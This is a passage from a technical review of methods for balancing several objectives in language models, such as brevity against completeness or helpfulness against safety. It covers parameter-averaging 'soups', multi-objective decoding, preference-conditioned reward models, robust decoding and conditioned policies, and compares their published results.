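| GRPO | 51.1% | **60.4%** | 60.7% |
| GDPO | **51.9%** | 59.0% | 59.3% |
| ORPG | 47.0% | 59.0% | **66.7%** |

The best choice among these models depends on how long the user will wait. GDPO is almost five points ahead of ORPG at the smallest budget and more than seven points behind at the largest. Training fixes each model's balance between short and complete answers, so the balance is the same whether the user needs a quick check or a careful solution. A developer who wants a balance between those of two models has to train again. The ORPG run took about 175 hours of processor time on NVIDIA H200 data-centre chips, for a model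 that is small by current standards. The developer may also need several attempts, since halving the weight on length in GDPO's original reward had almost no effect, but quartering it made a difference.

Wu and colleagues present adjustable weights as a way to give end users more control, for example in educational tools. In their method, however, only someone who can run the training can change the weights. Their short, medium and long models form a small policy library for one kind of question. Wu and colleagues did not test whether users could pick the right model from it, or whether a developer could produce intermediate lengths without another training run.

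## Rewarded soups: mixing the parameters of specialised models

Developers can also compute an intermediate model from models they already have. In *Rewarded soups*, Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained one expert model for each reward, then averaged the experts' parameters, the billions of numbers that make up a model. For a user who wants 70% brevity and 30% completeness, the operator multiplies each parameter of the brevity expert by 0.7 and the matching parameter of the completeness expert by 0.3, then adds the two products. The result is one model of the usual size and speed. The name comes from *model soups*, an earlier technique that averages models trained for the same goal with different settings.

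It is surprising that averaging parameters works at all. A network's output is a highly non-linear function of its parameters, and averaging generally fails for networks trained separately from scratch.

### One expert per reward, then an average

The method starts from a single language model that can already follow instructions. Developers run reinforcement learning once for each reward, always from that same starting model, which gives experts with parameters θ₁ to θ_N. For any *mixing weights* λ that are non-negative and sum to 1, the merged model is

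θ_λ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_N·θ_N

The operator can set the mixing weights equal to the user's preference weights, or try several mixes on held-out prompts and keep the one that scores best for that user. Trying several mixes takes some computing but no training. Ten objectives would need only ten training runs.

Ramé and colleagues base the method on two working hypotheses. The first is that, for every reward R_k and all mixing weights,

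R_k( Σ λ_i θ_i ) ≥ Σ λ_i R_k(θ_i)

The right-hand side is the average score from picking an expert at random for each prompt, with probabilities λ. Under the hypothesis, the merged model does at least as well on every reward as this random choice does on average. Researchers had observed in ordinary supervised training that performance does not collapse along the straight line between two models' parameters. The hypothesis extends this property, which is called *linear mode connectivity*.

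The second hypothesis is much stronger:

{ Σ λ_i θ_i : λ_i ≥ 0, Σ λ_i = 1 } contains a policy for every point on the Pareto front

Nobody knows the true Pareto front of a language model, so Ramé and colleagues tested whether soups are Pareto-optimal by comparing them with MORLHF, which trains a separate model for each balance of goals. In their experiments, "Pareto-optimal" therefore means about as good as MORLHF.

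Both hypotheses depend on the shared starting model. Fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly, and for small changes a network's output is close to a linear function of its parameters. Averaging the parameters therefore gives nearly the same result as averaging the outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the experts' parameters. Longer training could push the experts too far apart, but the mixes still worked when Ramé and colleagues doubled the number of training steps.

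### When an average is close to the best possible

Ramé and colleagues prove that the hypotheses hold approximately if each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters and the rewards curve along the same axes. Most smooth functions are nearly quadratic close to their maximum, so the quadratic approximation is reasonable as long as the experts stay close together.

In the simplest case, each reward falls equally fast in every direction away from its own expert:

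R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i ‖θ − θ_i‖²

Here η_i measures how steeply reward i falls. For preference weights μ, the best parameters are

θ* = Σ μ_i η_i θ_i / Σ μ_i η_i

This is a weighted average of the experts, so one of the soups is exactly optimal. But its mixing weights are proportional to μ_i η_i, so they usually differ from the preference weights. If one reward falls four times as steeply as the other and the user cares about both equally, the optimal soup gives 80% of the weight to the expert for the steeper reward and 20% to the other.

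When the steepness also varies between directions, no single mixing weight suits every parameter. The possible loss then depends on M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures along any axis. Suppose that each expert scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. The halfway mix scores 0.75 on both, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. For a user with equal weights, the best possible policy scores at most

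0.75 + ¼ · ((M − 1)/(M + 1))²

This is 0.78 if M is 2 and 0.92 if M is 10. In theory, then, soups are nearly optimal when the rewards curve in similar ways, but may fall well short of optimal otherwise.

### Complete and factual summaries

The main language test used LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, to write one-sentence summaries. One reward model scored the summaries for completeness and the other for factuality. Ramé and colleagues trained the experts with *low-rank adapters*, which leave the original parameters frozen and add a correction to the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few parameters.

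Hypervolume here is the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On Reuters news articles, soups scored 0.367 and separate training scored 0.340, which is about 7% better. On Reddit posts, soups scored 1.176 and separate training scored 1.186, which is less than 1% worse. The soups, however, needed only two training runs. The paper's text experiments, which also covered question answering, film reviews and a chat assistant, took 4,000 hours of processor time on NVIDIA RTX A6000 cards.

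These summaries were an easy test because the models wrote only 16 to 32 tokens, so their outputs could hardly differ in length, and because a good summary can be both complete and factual. Soups did worse when the rewards had less in common. In image captioning, Ramé and colleagues found that training for a metric called METEOR lowered the scores on the other metrics, and separate training beat soups when METEOR was one of the two rewards. The researchers expect less favourable results when rewards are fully opposed, because the experts end up further apart and the rewards' curvatures differ more.

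### Merging stated preferences

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, applied the same idea to preferences that users state in words. They chose three pairs of opposites: answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, concise or very informative answers, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. For each of the six preferences, GPT-4 picked the better of two responses by that criterion alone. Jang and colleagues used its choices to train reward models and then one expert model for each preference, all from Tulu-7B, an instruction-following version of LLaMA. A user picks one preference from each pair, and the system merges the three matching experts, so there are eight possible combinations.

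The strongest competitor was a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences written into the prompt. For each combination, judges compared answers to 50 prompts. They picked the better answer on each of the three preferences, and the answer that was better on more of them won. The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five, excluding ties.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
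|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | **55.2%** | 55.3% |
| One model trained on all combinations | 52.5% | **58.7%** |
| Imitation of responses GPT-4 preferred | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Preferences in the prompt, no training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Tulu-7B without preferences | 44.0% | 42.4% |

In direct comparisons between the top two methods, GPT-4 preferred the soups 53% of the time, while the 24 human judges preferred them only 44% of the time. The human result is probably the better guide, since GPT-4 had also chosen the preferred responses for training. But the evaluation used only 50 prompts, and Jang and colleagues had already used them to decide which version of each trained model to keep.

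The soups had a clearer advantage when Jang and colleagues added two more tones, sassy and sarcastic. They trained two new experts and left the other six alone, but they had to retrain the single model on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 preferred the soups in 59% of the comparisons where it picked a winner. When GPT-4 judged overall helpfulness, the soups and the single model both did about as well as the original Tulu-7B, and ordinary RLHF did best.

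This experiment provides limited evidence about the conflict between short and complete answers, because Jang and colleagues never merged the concise expert with the informative one. Users chose one of the two, and the system merged it with experts for tone and difficulty. The experiment therefore did not test whether a soup can produce an answer of medium length.

### Training the experts on mixed rewards

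Plain averaging has trouble with just such intermediate balances. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate the problem with a model that has only two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first expert ends up at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). The second reward is four times as steep in the y direction, so a user who weights both rewards equally should get a model that is halfway between the experts in x but much closer to the second expert in y.

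| Model | Parameters (x, y) | Equally weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | (2, −0.6) | −2.60 |
| Halfway average of the two experts | (2, 0) | −3.50 |
| Best average of the two experts | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Halfway average of two models trained on 60/40 mixes | (2, −0.58) | −2.60 |

Better mixing weights recover about 70% of the loss in this example. The rest remains because the straight line between the experts doesn't pass through the best point. (Later work on combining predictions proves that parameter averaging can miss the optimum.)

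Bone Soups moves the experts instead. Each expert's reward gives a share β to one objective and divides the rest equally among the others. With two objectives and β = 0.6, one expert trains on 60% helpfulness and 40% harmlessness, and the other on the reverse. If B is the matrix whose columns are the experts' reward weights, then the mixing weights for a user with preference weights μ are

λ = B⁻¹ μ

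A user who wants 60% helpfulness gets the first expert unchanged. For 80% helpfulness, the formula gives λ = (2, −1), which means doubling the first expert's parameters and subtracting the second's. The method interpolates between the two experts only for preferences between 40% and 60% helpfulness, and extrapolates for all others. A further step moves the merged model another 10% to 50% away from the starting model, with the amount chosen on validation data.

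Xie and colleagues tested the method with LLaMA-2 7B and T5-large, which they trained using the question-answering data and reward models of Wu and colleagues. They report hypervolumes, where higher is better.

| Objectives | Model | Rewarded Soups | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality and relevance | T5-large | 0.28 | **0.35** |
| Completeness and relevance | T5-large | 0.82 | **0.86** |
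| Factuality and completeness | T5-large | 0.17 | **0.20** |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | LLaMA-2 7B | 1.06 | **1.24** |
| Helpfulness and humour | LLaMA-2 7B | 1.12 | **1.24** |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | LLaMA-2 7B | 0.61 | **1.12** |

Bone Soups did better on all six pairs. The smallest gain, about 5%, was for completeness and relevance, the pair closest to the choice between a thorough answer and a short one.

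Some of the improvement may have little to do with merging. When Xie and colleagues trained an expert on factuality alone, it moved away from the starting model so quickly that they had to stop the run early. An expert trained on a mixed reward was more stable and more factual, although factuality made up only part of its reward. The formula for the mixing weights matters too. Merging the same experts using the preference weights directly as mixing weights gave worse results than Rewarded Soups for the factuality and completeness pair, and only slightly better results for the other two question-answering pairs.

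The extra compute is moderate. Xie and colleagues chose β from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by training with each value for 20% of the usual steps, which increases the compute needed to train the experts by up to 60%. Each run also needs scores from every reward model. They did no human evaluation, but GPT-4 also preferred Bone Soups to Rewarded Soups for factuality and relevance.

### A different mix for each input

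Bone Soups still applies one set of mixing weights to the whole network and to every prompt. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, let the mix vary. Their method, HoE, takes existing single-objective models, subtracts the starting model's parameters from each and compresses the difference into a low-rank adapter. It creates more adapters for intermediate balances with merging rules that strengthen parameter changes useful to all objectives and suppress conflicting ones. For an input x, each layer computes

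output = W x + Σ ω_i(x) · B_i A_i x

where W is the frozen weight matrix, B_i A_i is the adapter of expert i, and ω_i(x) is its mixing weight. In a plain soup, ω_i would be the same number everywhere. In HoE, small networks called routers calculate it from x. Each router serves one set of preference weights, and for a user in between, the system blends the nearest ones. Li and colleagues train the routers to raise the lowest weighted score instead of the sum, so that they can reach balanced policies that no weighted sum selects.

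Li and colleagues reported that HoE beat Rewarded Soups in all seven of their two-objective tests and came close to separate training. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) later compared the two methods on LLaMA-2-7B for three tasks, averaging the weighted scores over many preference weights. Rewarded Soups scored slightly higher on all three, with 0.750 against HoE's 0.743 on safety-critical questions, 0.665 against 0.640 on summaries, and 0.701 against 0.690 on assistant dialogues. They ran HoE only once per task, so these small differences may be chance, but they did not find the large advantage for HoE that Li and colleagues had reported.

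The same data show that plain averaging can handle opposed goals poorly. On the safety-critical questions, the helpfulness expert scored 0.98 for helpfulness and the safety expert 0.96 for safety, on scales from 0 to 1. Even if each scored 0 on the other goal, choosing between them by coin toss would average 0.49 for a user who weights the two goals equally. The quadratic theory predicts at least 0.73 for the halfway mix, but the mix scored 0.52, hardly better than the coin toss.

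### Searching for better combinations

Evolutionary Soups (August 2026) also varies the mix by prompt and by layer, but finds the mixing rules by trial and error. Kong and colleagues first measured how much a different mix for each prompt could help, because a harmless question can safely get a mix that favours helpfulness, while a dangerous one needs more weight on safety. On the safety-critical questions, with equal preference weights, choosing the best mix for each prompt scored 0.65, compared with 0.58 when the preference weights were used as the mixing weights. With unequal preference weights, the gain reached 25% on summaries.

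These figures are upper limits, because Kong and colleagues chose each mix after seeing how its answer scored. Choosing the best of many answers raises the score even when the prompts don't need different mixes. For example, the helpfulness expert should have been close to the best choice for a user who cared only about helpfulness, but picking a mix for each prompt still raised the score by 6%.

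In Evolutionary Soups, a *gating network* of about a million parameters uses the model's internal state at each layer to set that layer's mixing weights. The experts stay fixed. The search begins with a random population of gating networks, 20 for two objectives and 40 for three. Each generation, it creates new networks by combining the parameters of two parents and adding random noise, then scores old and new networks on 1,024 fresh prompts. It discards the dominated networks and fills the next population by repeatedly adding the one that increases the hypervolume most. The final population is a policy library, from which the operator picks the network with the best recorded scores for a user's preference weights.

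Kong and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time on the safety-critical questions. Higher hypervolumes are better here.

| Version | LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | **0.807** | **0.888** |
| Older rule for choosing survivors | 0.786 | 0.879 |
| One mix for all layers | 0.654 | 0.871 |
| Gradient training instead of evolution (HoE) | 0.603 | 0.846 |

They call per-layer mixing and evolution decisive. That fits the LLaMA results, but with Qwen, using the same mix for all layers came within 2% of the full method.

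Evolutionary Soups had a higher average weighted score than Rewarded Soups on all three tasks, with 0.776 against 0.750 on safety-critical questions, 0.730 against 0.665 on summaries and 0.732 against 0.701 on assistant dialogues. However, the comparison favours Evolutionary Soups, because Kong and colleagues picked the best-matching gating network for each user but set the mixing weights in Rewarded Soups equal to the preference weights. Ramé and colleagues had suggested choosing the mixing weights on held-out prompts as an alternative, and in the two-parameter example better weights recovered most of the loss.

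The gain was larger with equal weights on helpfulness and safety, the balance where plain averaging did worst. Evolutionary Soups scored 0.61 there, against 0.52 for the plain soup and 0.59 for a model trained specifically for that balance. One set of sample answers suggests that a single response can also balance the two goals. When asked how to hack a computer network, the most helpful version began to explain, and the safest gave a one-line refusal. The balanced version refused, explained that hacking was illegal and suggested resources for learning about network security. It scored 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.74 for safety, while choosing at random between the other two answers would average about 0.61 and 0.49. Kong and colleagues selected these answers as illustrations, so the examples do not show how often this happens.

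Evolutionary Soups used more than three times as much processor time as Rewarded Soups, for average gains of 3% to 10%. Training the experts for all three tasks took 152 hours on NVIDIA B200 chips, which is all Rewarded Soups needs. Evolving the gating networks took another 350 hours, compared with 140 for HoE's routers. The total was still about half of what it would take to train a separate model for every balance tested. Evolutionary Soups also has to run every expert's adapter for each token, whereas a plain soup runs as one model. Each adapter adds only about 0.19 gigabytes to a 14-gigabyte model.

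On the assistant dialogues, separate training still did better, averaging 0.746. Kong and colleagues attribute the gap to the frozen experts, because a gating network can only combine what those experts have already learned. They suggest training the experts and the gating networks together, which would lose some of the convenience of reusing finished models.

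## Multi-objective decoding: mixing the predictions of specialised models

Developers can also combine the experts' predictions instead of their parameters. Each expert scores the same candidates for the next token, and a formula merges the scores. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this multi-objective decoding (MOD) in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. As with parameter averaging, each objective needs one training run, and the preference weights are applied only when the model is used. Under certain conditions the formula gives the best possible policy, but the practical version only approximates that policy.

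### Why the experts' probabilities multiply

Suppose expert i maximises reward r_i under a KL penalty of strength β. If training succeeds completely, the expert gives a response y to a prompt x the probability

π_i(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r_i(x, y) / β ) / Z_i(x)

where π₀ is the starting model and Z_i(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Now raise each expert's probability to its preference weight w_i and multiply the results:

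Π π_i(y|x)^{w_i} = π₀(y|x) · exp( Σ w_i r_i(x, y) / β ) / Π Z_i(x)^{w_i}

The weights sum to 1, so the starting model appears exactly once. The denominator is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The result is the best policy for the weighted reward Σ w_i r_i under the same penalty, which MORLHF would need training to reach. The calculation needs neither the reward models nor the starting model.

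The method depends on the KL penalty. Shi and colleagues imagine four possible responses, which score (1, −1), (−1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0) on two rewards. Without a penalty, each expert always gives the response that scores 1 on its own reward, so the experts' probabilities don't distinguish the last two responses. With the penalty, both experts give (0.5, 0.5) a higher probability than (0, 0), and the equally weighted product of their probabilities ranks (0.5, 0.5) highest of the four.

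The result also requires every expert to have the same β. An expert trained with half the penalty would count for twice its stated weight. Real experts are also never perfectly trained. Shi and colleagues prove that the loss from imperfect training is at most proportional to the largest error in any expert's log-probability for a response, but the multiplier grows exponentially with the experts' distance from the starting model. For long answers, where small errors add up over hundreds of tokens, this guarantee is probably too loose to be very useful.

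MOD also inherits the trouble that weighted sums have with balanced answers, because it aims to copy the best policy for a weighted sum.

### From whole responses to single tokens

Suppose an answer has reached a point where it could end or go on, and the only possible next tokens are "stop" and "continue". The succinct expert gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the complete expert gives 0.2 and 0.8. For a user who puts a weight of 0.75 on succinctness, the products are

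stop: 0.8^0.75 × 0.2^0.25 ≈ 0.566

continue: 0.2^0.75 × 0.8^0.25 ≈ 0.283

After rescaling, "stop" has a probability of 2/3 and "continue" 1/3.

However, the proof concerns the probabilities of whole responses, and rescaling at every token gives a different result. Suppose "stop" ends the answer, while "continue" leads to one of two closing sentences. The succinct expert gives these sentences probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the complete expert gives 0.1 and 0.9. Applying the formula to the three complete responses gives the short answer a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.67. The two longer responses become less likely because each contains a closing sentence to which one expert gives a low probability. The token-by-token rule misses this effect because it chooses between "stop" and "continue" without using the probabilities of the closing sentences.

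In general, the exact rule multiplies each token's score by a factor that measures how closely the experts' predictions agree across all possible continuations. The factor is 1 if they agree completely and smaller if they don't. Calculating it requires summing over all those continuations, which is impossible in practice, so MOD leaves it out and tends to overrate tokens after which the experts' predictions differ.

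Shi and colleagues simplify further by always taking the token with the highest product. Their theorem supports a version of this for whole responses. It shows that the response with the highest product is the most likely under the starting model among all responses with at least the same weighted reward. Choosing the best token at each step may miss that response, which they list as a limitation. It also makes individual decisions switch abruptly as the weights change. In the example, the model always stops if succinctness has a weight above 0.5 and always continues if it has less. A long answer contains many such decisions that switch at different weights, so the answer as a whole can still change gradually.

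### A proof against parameter averaging

The same paper shows that parameter averaging sometimes cannot reach the best policy with any mixing weights. The counterexample is a small two-layer network that chooses among three responses. Each of the three rewards gives 1 point to one response and 0 to the others. The starting model gives the three responses equal probability, and β is 1.

A network turns its raw outputs, or *logits*, into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. In this example, each expert has a logit of 1 for its own response and 0 for the others, which is optimal. But the network multiplies its two layers together, so averaging the experts with mixing weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ produces logits of λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃². A user with preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 needs logits that are 1/3 apart. Because squares can't be negative, the smallest such logits are 0, 1/3 and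 2/3. The mixing weights are their square roots, which add up to at least 1.39 or so. Mixing weights have to sum to 1, so no average works.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 23% | 32% | 45% |
| Product of the experts' probabilities | 23% | 32% | 45% |
| Average of their parameters, using the preference weights | 27% | 30% | 42% |

The proof shows that a gap can exist but not that it is large, and here it is only a few percentage points. In a more dramatic but less realistic demonstration, Shi and colleagues took two T5-large experts for relevance and factuality, trained on Wu and colleagues' data, and reversed the signs of two sets of parameters in the last layers of one of them. The reversals cancel out, so that expert behaved exactly as before. Averaging the two experts' parameters had worked about as well as MOD before the reversal, but afterwards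 it gave clearly worse results than MOD, which uses only the experts' predictions. Experts fine-tuned from the same starting model are unlikely to end up with reversed signs, so this problem matters mainly for models that don't share a starting model.

### How MOD performed

The first test used LLaMA-2 7B to summarise Reddit posts, with one expert for summary quality and one for faithfulness to the post. Over 11 sets of preference weights, MOD generally did better than both Rewarded Soups and MORLHF. MORLHF trains a model for each set of weights, while MOD combines the same two experts, so MORLHF's weaker results suggest that its training runs (100 batches each) had not reached the optimum.

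On the Helpful Assistant task, built from dialogues that Anthropic collected, MOD combined experts for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. It beat Rewarded Soups on every pair of objectives, but MORLHF did better than MOD on harmlessness and humour. With all three objectives weighted equally, Shi and colleagues report a 12.8% higher overall reward than parameter merging (see the table for the source of this figure).

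| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness expert | **1.91** | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness expert | −0.83 | **1.62** | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour expert | −0.11 | 0.45 | **1.64** | **0.66** |
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The 12.8% improvement is the difference between scores of 0.39 and 0.44. The percentage means little because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score would cut the improvement to 3.6%. Picking one of the three experts at random would average 0.41, close to both methods' scores, and the humour expert alone scored 0.66. That expert may have moved further from the starting model, but Shi and colleagues could not measure that distance for MOD because MOD always picks the top token. MOD had the higher weighted score for seven of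 the ten sets of weights tested across the three objectives. Rewarded Soups scored higher for the other three, all of which gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4.

For the safety test, the experts learned from pairs of answers in which one was more helpful or safer, without a separate reward model. MOD generally beat Rewarded Soups but did slightly worse than a method that retrains the model for each balance of helpfulness and safety. The test used only 200 prompts.

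Unlike parameter averaging, MOD can also combine models of different sizes, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other on general feedback. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the mix solved 45% of a set of programming problems, compared with 42% for the coding model alone, and the rate of toxic output fell from 5% to 0.6%. With equal weights, the mix solved only 22%, fewer than any of the three models did alone, so the best weights have to be found by testing.

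The weights can be negative. Giving the helpfulness expert a weight of 2 and the safety expert a weight of −1 made the answers more harmful than those of the helpfulness expert alone, with the harmlessness score falling from −8.3 to −12.0. Anyone with access to both experts' probabilities can thus use the safety expert to make answers more harmful. At slightly more extreme weights, the model made by averaging the experts' parameters repeated a single word.

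MOD's main drawback is that every expert has to run for every token, so three objectives take roughly three times the computation of one model. Storing the experts as low-rank adapters on a shared model saves memory, but most of the computation remains. For large models, Shi and colleagues suggest training only small experts. The method divides each small expert's probabilities by those the same model gave before this training, raises the ratio to the power of the expert's preference weight, and multiplies the large model's probabilities by the results.

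### Steering a frozen model with a small one

GenARM (2025) takes a similar approach. It leaves the main model frozen and guides it with small *autoregressive reward models*, which are themselves language models. Each learns from pairs of responses to give the preferred one a higher total log-probability, so its probability for each token serves as a reward for that token. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, give the combined rule for the next token as

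π(token) ∝ π_base(token) · Π π_i(token)^{w_i/β}

where π_base is the frozen model and π_i is the reward model for objective i. Suppose the frozen model gives "stop" a probability of 0.3, and the weighted reward models favour "stop" by two to one. With β = 1, the probability rises to 0.46. With β = 0.5, it rises to 0.63.

GenARM still runs one reward model per objective, and each learns without regard to the others, so their combined advice may not match the user's weights. Lin and colleagues replace them with a single Preference-aware Autoregressive Reward Model (PARM), which receives the weights as an input. Each adapted weight matrix becomes

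θ(w) = θ₀ + s · ( B₁W₁A₁ + B₂W₂(w)A₂ )

Here θ₀ is the original matrix, s is a scaling factor, and the A and B matrices are thin, as in an ordinary low-rank adapter. Of the two small matrices, W₁ is the same for all users and W₂ is calculated from the preference weights w. In each training step, the system draws random values of w, measures the loss on each objective's data, and minimises the weighted sum. This trains a single reward model to guide generation for any preference weights.

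Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, argue that PARM's shared and preference-specific parts get in each other's way. Their model computes one set of internal features h for all users and then adjusts them:

h̃ = (1 + γ) ⊙ h + η

The symbol ⊙ means that each feature has its own multiplier. The vectors γ and η come from a weighted mix of short descriptions of the objectives, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing." The preference weights therefore turn existing features up or down rather than controlling separate ones. UniARM also trains on an overall judgement of which response is better for the chosen weights.

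Both papers tested the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B. They report hypervolume and the average weighted score over 11 sets of preference weights, and higher is better on both metrics.

| Method | Hypervolume, Lin and colleagues | Weighted score, Lin and colleagues | Hypervolume, Xie and colleagues | Weighted score, Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.8 | 1.40 | 68.5 | 1.61 |
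| MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 | 88.7 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 97.7 | 1.78 |
| PARM | **113.4** | **2.59** | 109.0 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | – | – | **129.2** | **3.58** |

MOD beat Rewarded Soups in both papers, which is better evidence of its advantage than the 12.8% figure. GenARM's results show that hypervolume can mislead. In the first paper, GenARM covered more of the score space than MOD or Rewarded Soups but satisfied the stated preferences least of all the methods. Its weighted score more than doubled in the second paper, so the size of PARM's advantage over it is uncertain. UniARM's lead also needs some caution, because the reward models that graded its answers appear to have labelled its training data.

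When Xie and colleagues removed the overall judgement from training, UniARM's weighted score fell from 3.58 to 3.23, still well above PARM's. The new way of adjusting features therefore seems to account for more than half of the gain. On a sample question about vandalising a classroom, UniARM's answers also changed more smoothly than PARM's as the weights changed. When the weight on helpfulness fell from 0.6 to 0.5, PARM's helpfulness score rose from 3.8 to 11.1, and at 0.4 the model switched abruptly from instructions to harmless ideas for decorating the room. UniARM gave intermediate answers that discouraged vandalism but suggested pranks. However, it is doubtful that anyone wants a partly harmful answer to such a question.

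Using one reward model for all objectives saves time. With 7-billion-parameter reward models guiding a 13-billion-parameter model toward three objectives, GenARM took 18.6 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while PARM and UniARM each took 8.7. The saving was only about a fifth when Lin and colleagues used 1.1-billion-parameter reward models to guide a 7-billion-parameter model, presumably because running the main model took most of the time.

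The small model can guide a much larger one, but Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMdoctor* that this may limit the larger model, which ends up imitating the small one. They also object that the reward model is trained on judgements of whole responses, so it has to spread each judgement over all the tokens and may reward neutral words such as "and". They instead prompt the same model to be helpful and then unhelpful, and reward only the tokens whose probability differs clearly between the two prompts.

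The first objection depends on β. In the 13-billion-parameter test, Xie and colleagues set β to 0.1, which raises the reward model's probabilities to the tenth power. In the "stop" example, that would lift the probability from 0.3 to over 0.99, so the frozen model would have almost no influence. In the safety test, β was 1, and replacing the frozen 7-billion-parameter model with one of 65 billion raised PARM's weighted score from 2.75 to 3.52 but UniARM's only from 3.58 to 3.76. These scores measure helpfulness and harmlessness, so they would not show whether the larger model lost some of its knowledge or reasoning ability.

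### Protecting the worst-served objective

All these methods need someone to choose the weights. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, instead let the system choose them, with the aim of raising whichever objective is doing worst. They call the method Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD) and describe it as a game:

max over π, min over w of [ λ Σ w_g V_g(π) − KL( π ‖ π₀ ) ]

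V_g is the expected final score on objective g, given what the model has written so far, and λ sets how much the scores matter relative to the KL penalty. The method chooses the policy that performs best under its worst-case weights. For any fixed weights, the best policy has the same exponential form as in the derivation of MOD. Substituting this policy into the objective leaves a convex problem in the weights alone, which a few rounds of simple updates can solve approximately.

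In practice, the model writes 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each. A *value function* for each objective, trained on finished responses, predicts the final score each block will lead to. RMOD works out the weights, keeps the block with the highest weighted value, and repeats this for the next block.

Suppose there are only two candidates, with predicted scores for succinctness and completeness of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4). With equal weights, the first scores higher, at 0.55 to 0.45. Moving weight towards completeness lowers both candidates' weighted scores, so the opponent puts all the weight on completeness. RMOD therefore picks the second candidate, whose lowest score is 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the first.

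This still doesn't guarantee a balanced answer. RMOD picks the block with the highest weighted sum, so it can never select a candidate that no weighting favours, even if that candidate's lowest score is higher than any other candidate's. It can partly make up for this by choosing new weights for the next block. The method also depends on how the reward models are scaled. Adding a constant to one reward can change which objective counts as the worst in RMOD, although it has no effect on MOD.

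Son and colleagues tested RMOD on Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored each answer separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and an answer won if its lower score beat the lower score of the original model's answer. RMOD won 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the same procedure with equal weights and 54.6% for a model trained on the average of the two rewards. Even with a thousand prompts, the 1.5-point gap between RMOD and equal weights could be due to chance. RMOD looked better when reward models scored the answers. On a dataset with five objectives, equal weights lowered safety while improving the other objectives, whereas RMOD raised safety. RMOD also had better worst-case scores than equal weights with up to ten objectives, although both methods did worse as the number of objectives grew.

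RMOD is slow mainly because it writes 16 candidates; choosing the weights adds little time. It took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for the version with equal weights and 0.32 for the plain model. Son and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the original model on RMOD's answers. This model ran at the original speed and won 57.9% of the comparisons. Users lose no control when RMOD's behaviour is fixed in a single model, because RMOD doesn't take their preferences into account anyway.

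## One model that takes the desired balance as an input

Rewarded Soups and multi-objective decoding train experts on fixed objectives and combine them later. Neither method trains the combination itself, so the quality of an intermediate balance depends on how well the combining rule works. A *conditioned policy* is a single model that receives the preference weights as an input and trains on many settings of them, including intermediate ones. PARM applies this idea to a small reward model that guides a frozen language model. The methods below apply it to the model that writes the answers. Some use the preference weights to change the model's parameters, and others write the preference weights, or target scores, into the prompt.

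### Mixing the parameters during training

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditioned Language Policy*, turned parameter averaging into a training method, which they call CLP. Each training step draws a prompt and random preference weights, builds a model for those weights and has it write a response. The update then improves the parameters for that particular mix. Over many steps, training maximises

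E[ (1 − κ) · Σ w_i r_i(x, y) − κ · KL( π_{κ,w} ‖ π₀ ) ]

where the average covers prompts, responses and random draws of the weights w. The number κ sets the strength of the KL penalty. It can vary as well, so a user can also choose how far the model departs from its starting point.

CLP keeps one set of parameters θ_i for each objective and mixes them:

θ(κ, w) = (1 − b) · Σ w_i θ_i + b · θ₀

Here θ₀ is the starting model's parameters, and κ determines b. If b is 0, this is the formula for Rewarded Soups. But Rewarded Soups trains its experts separately, whereas CLP computes every update through the mixture, so its sets of parameters adapt to being mixed.

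The mixture can cover all or part of the network. Full-CLP mixes every parameter. Attn-CLP mixes only the attention layers, which carry information between words, and logit-CLP mixes only the last layer, which scores the possible next tokens. In both, all objectives share the remaining parameters. Attn-CLP adds about a fifth as much memory as full-CLP.

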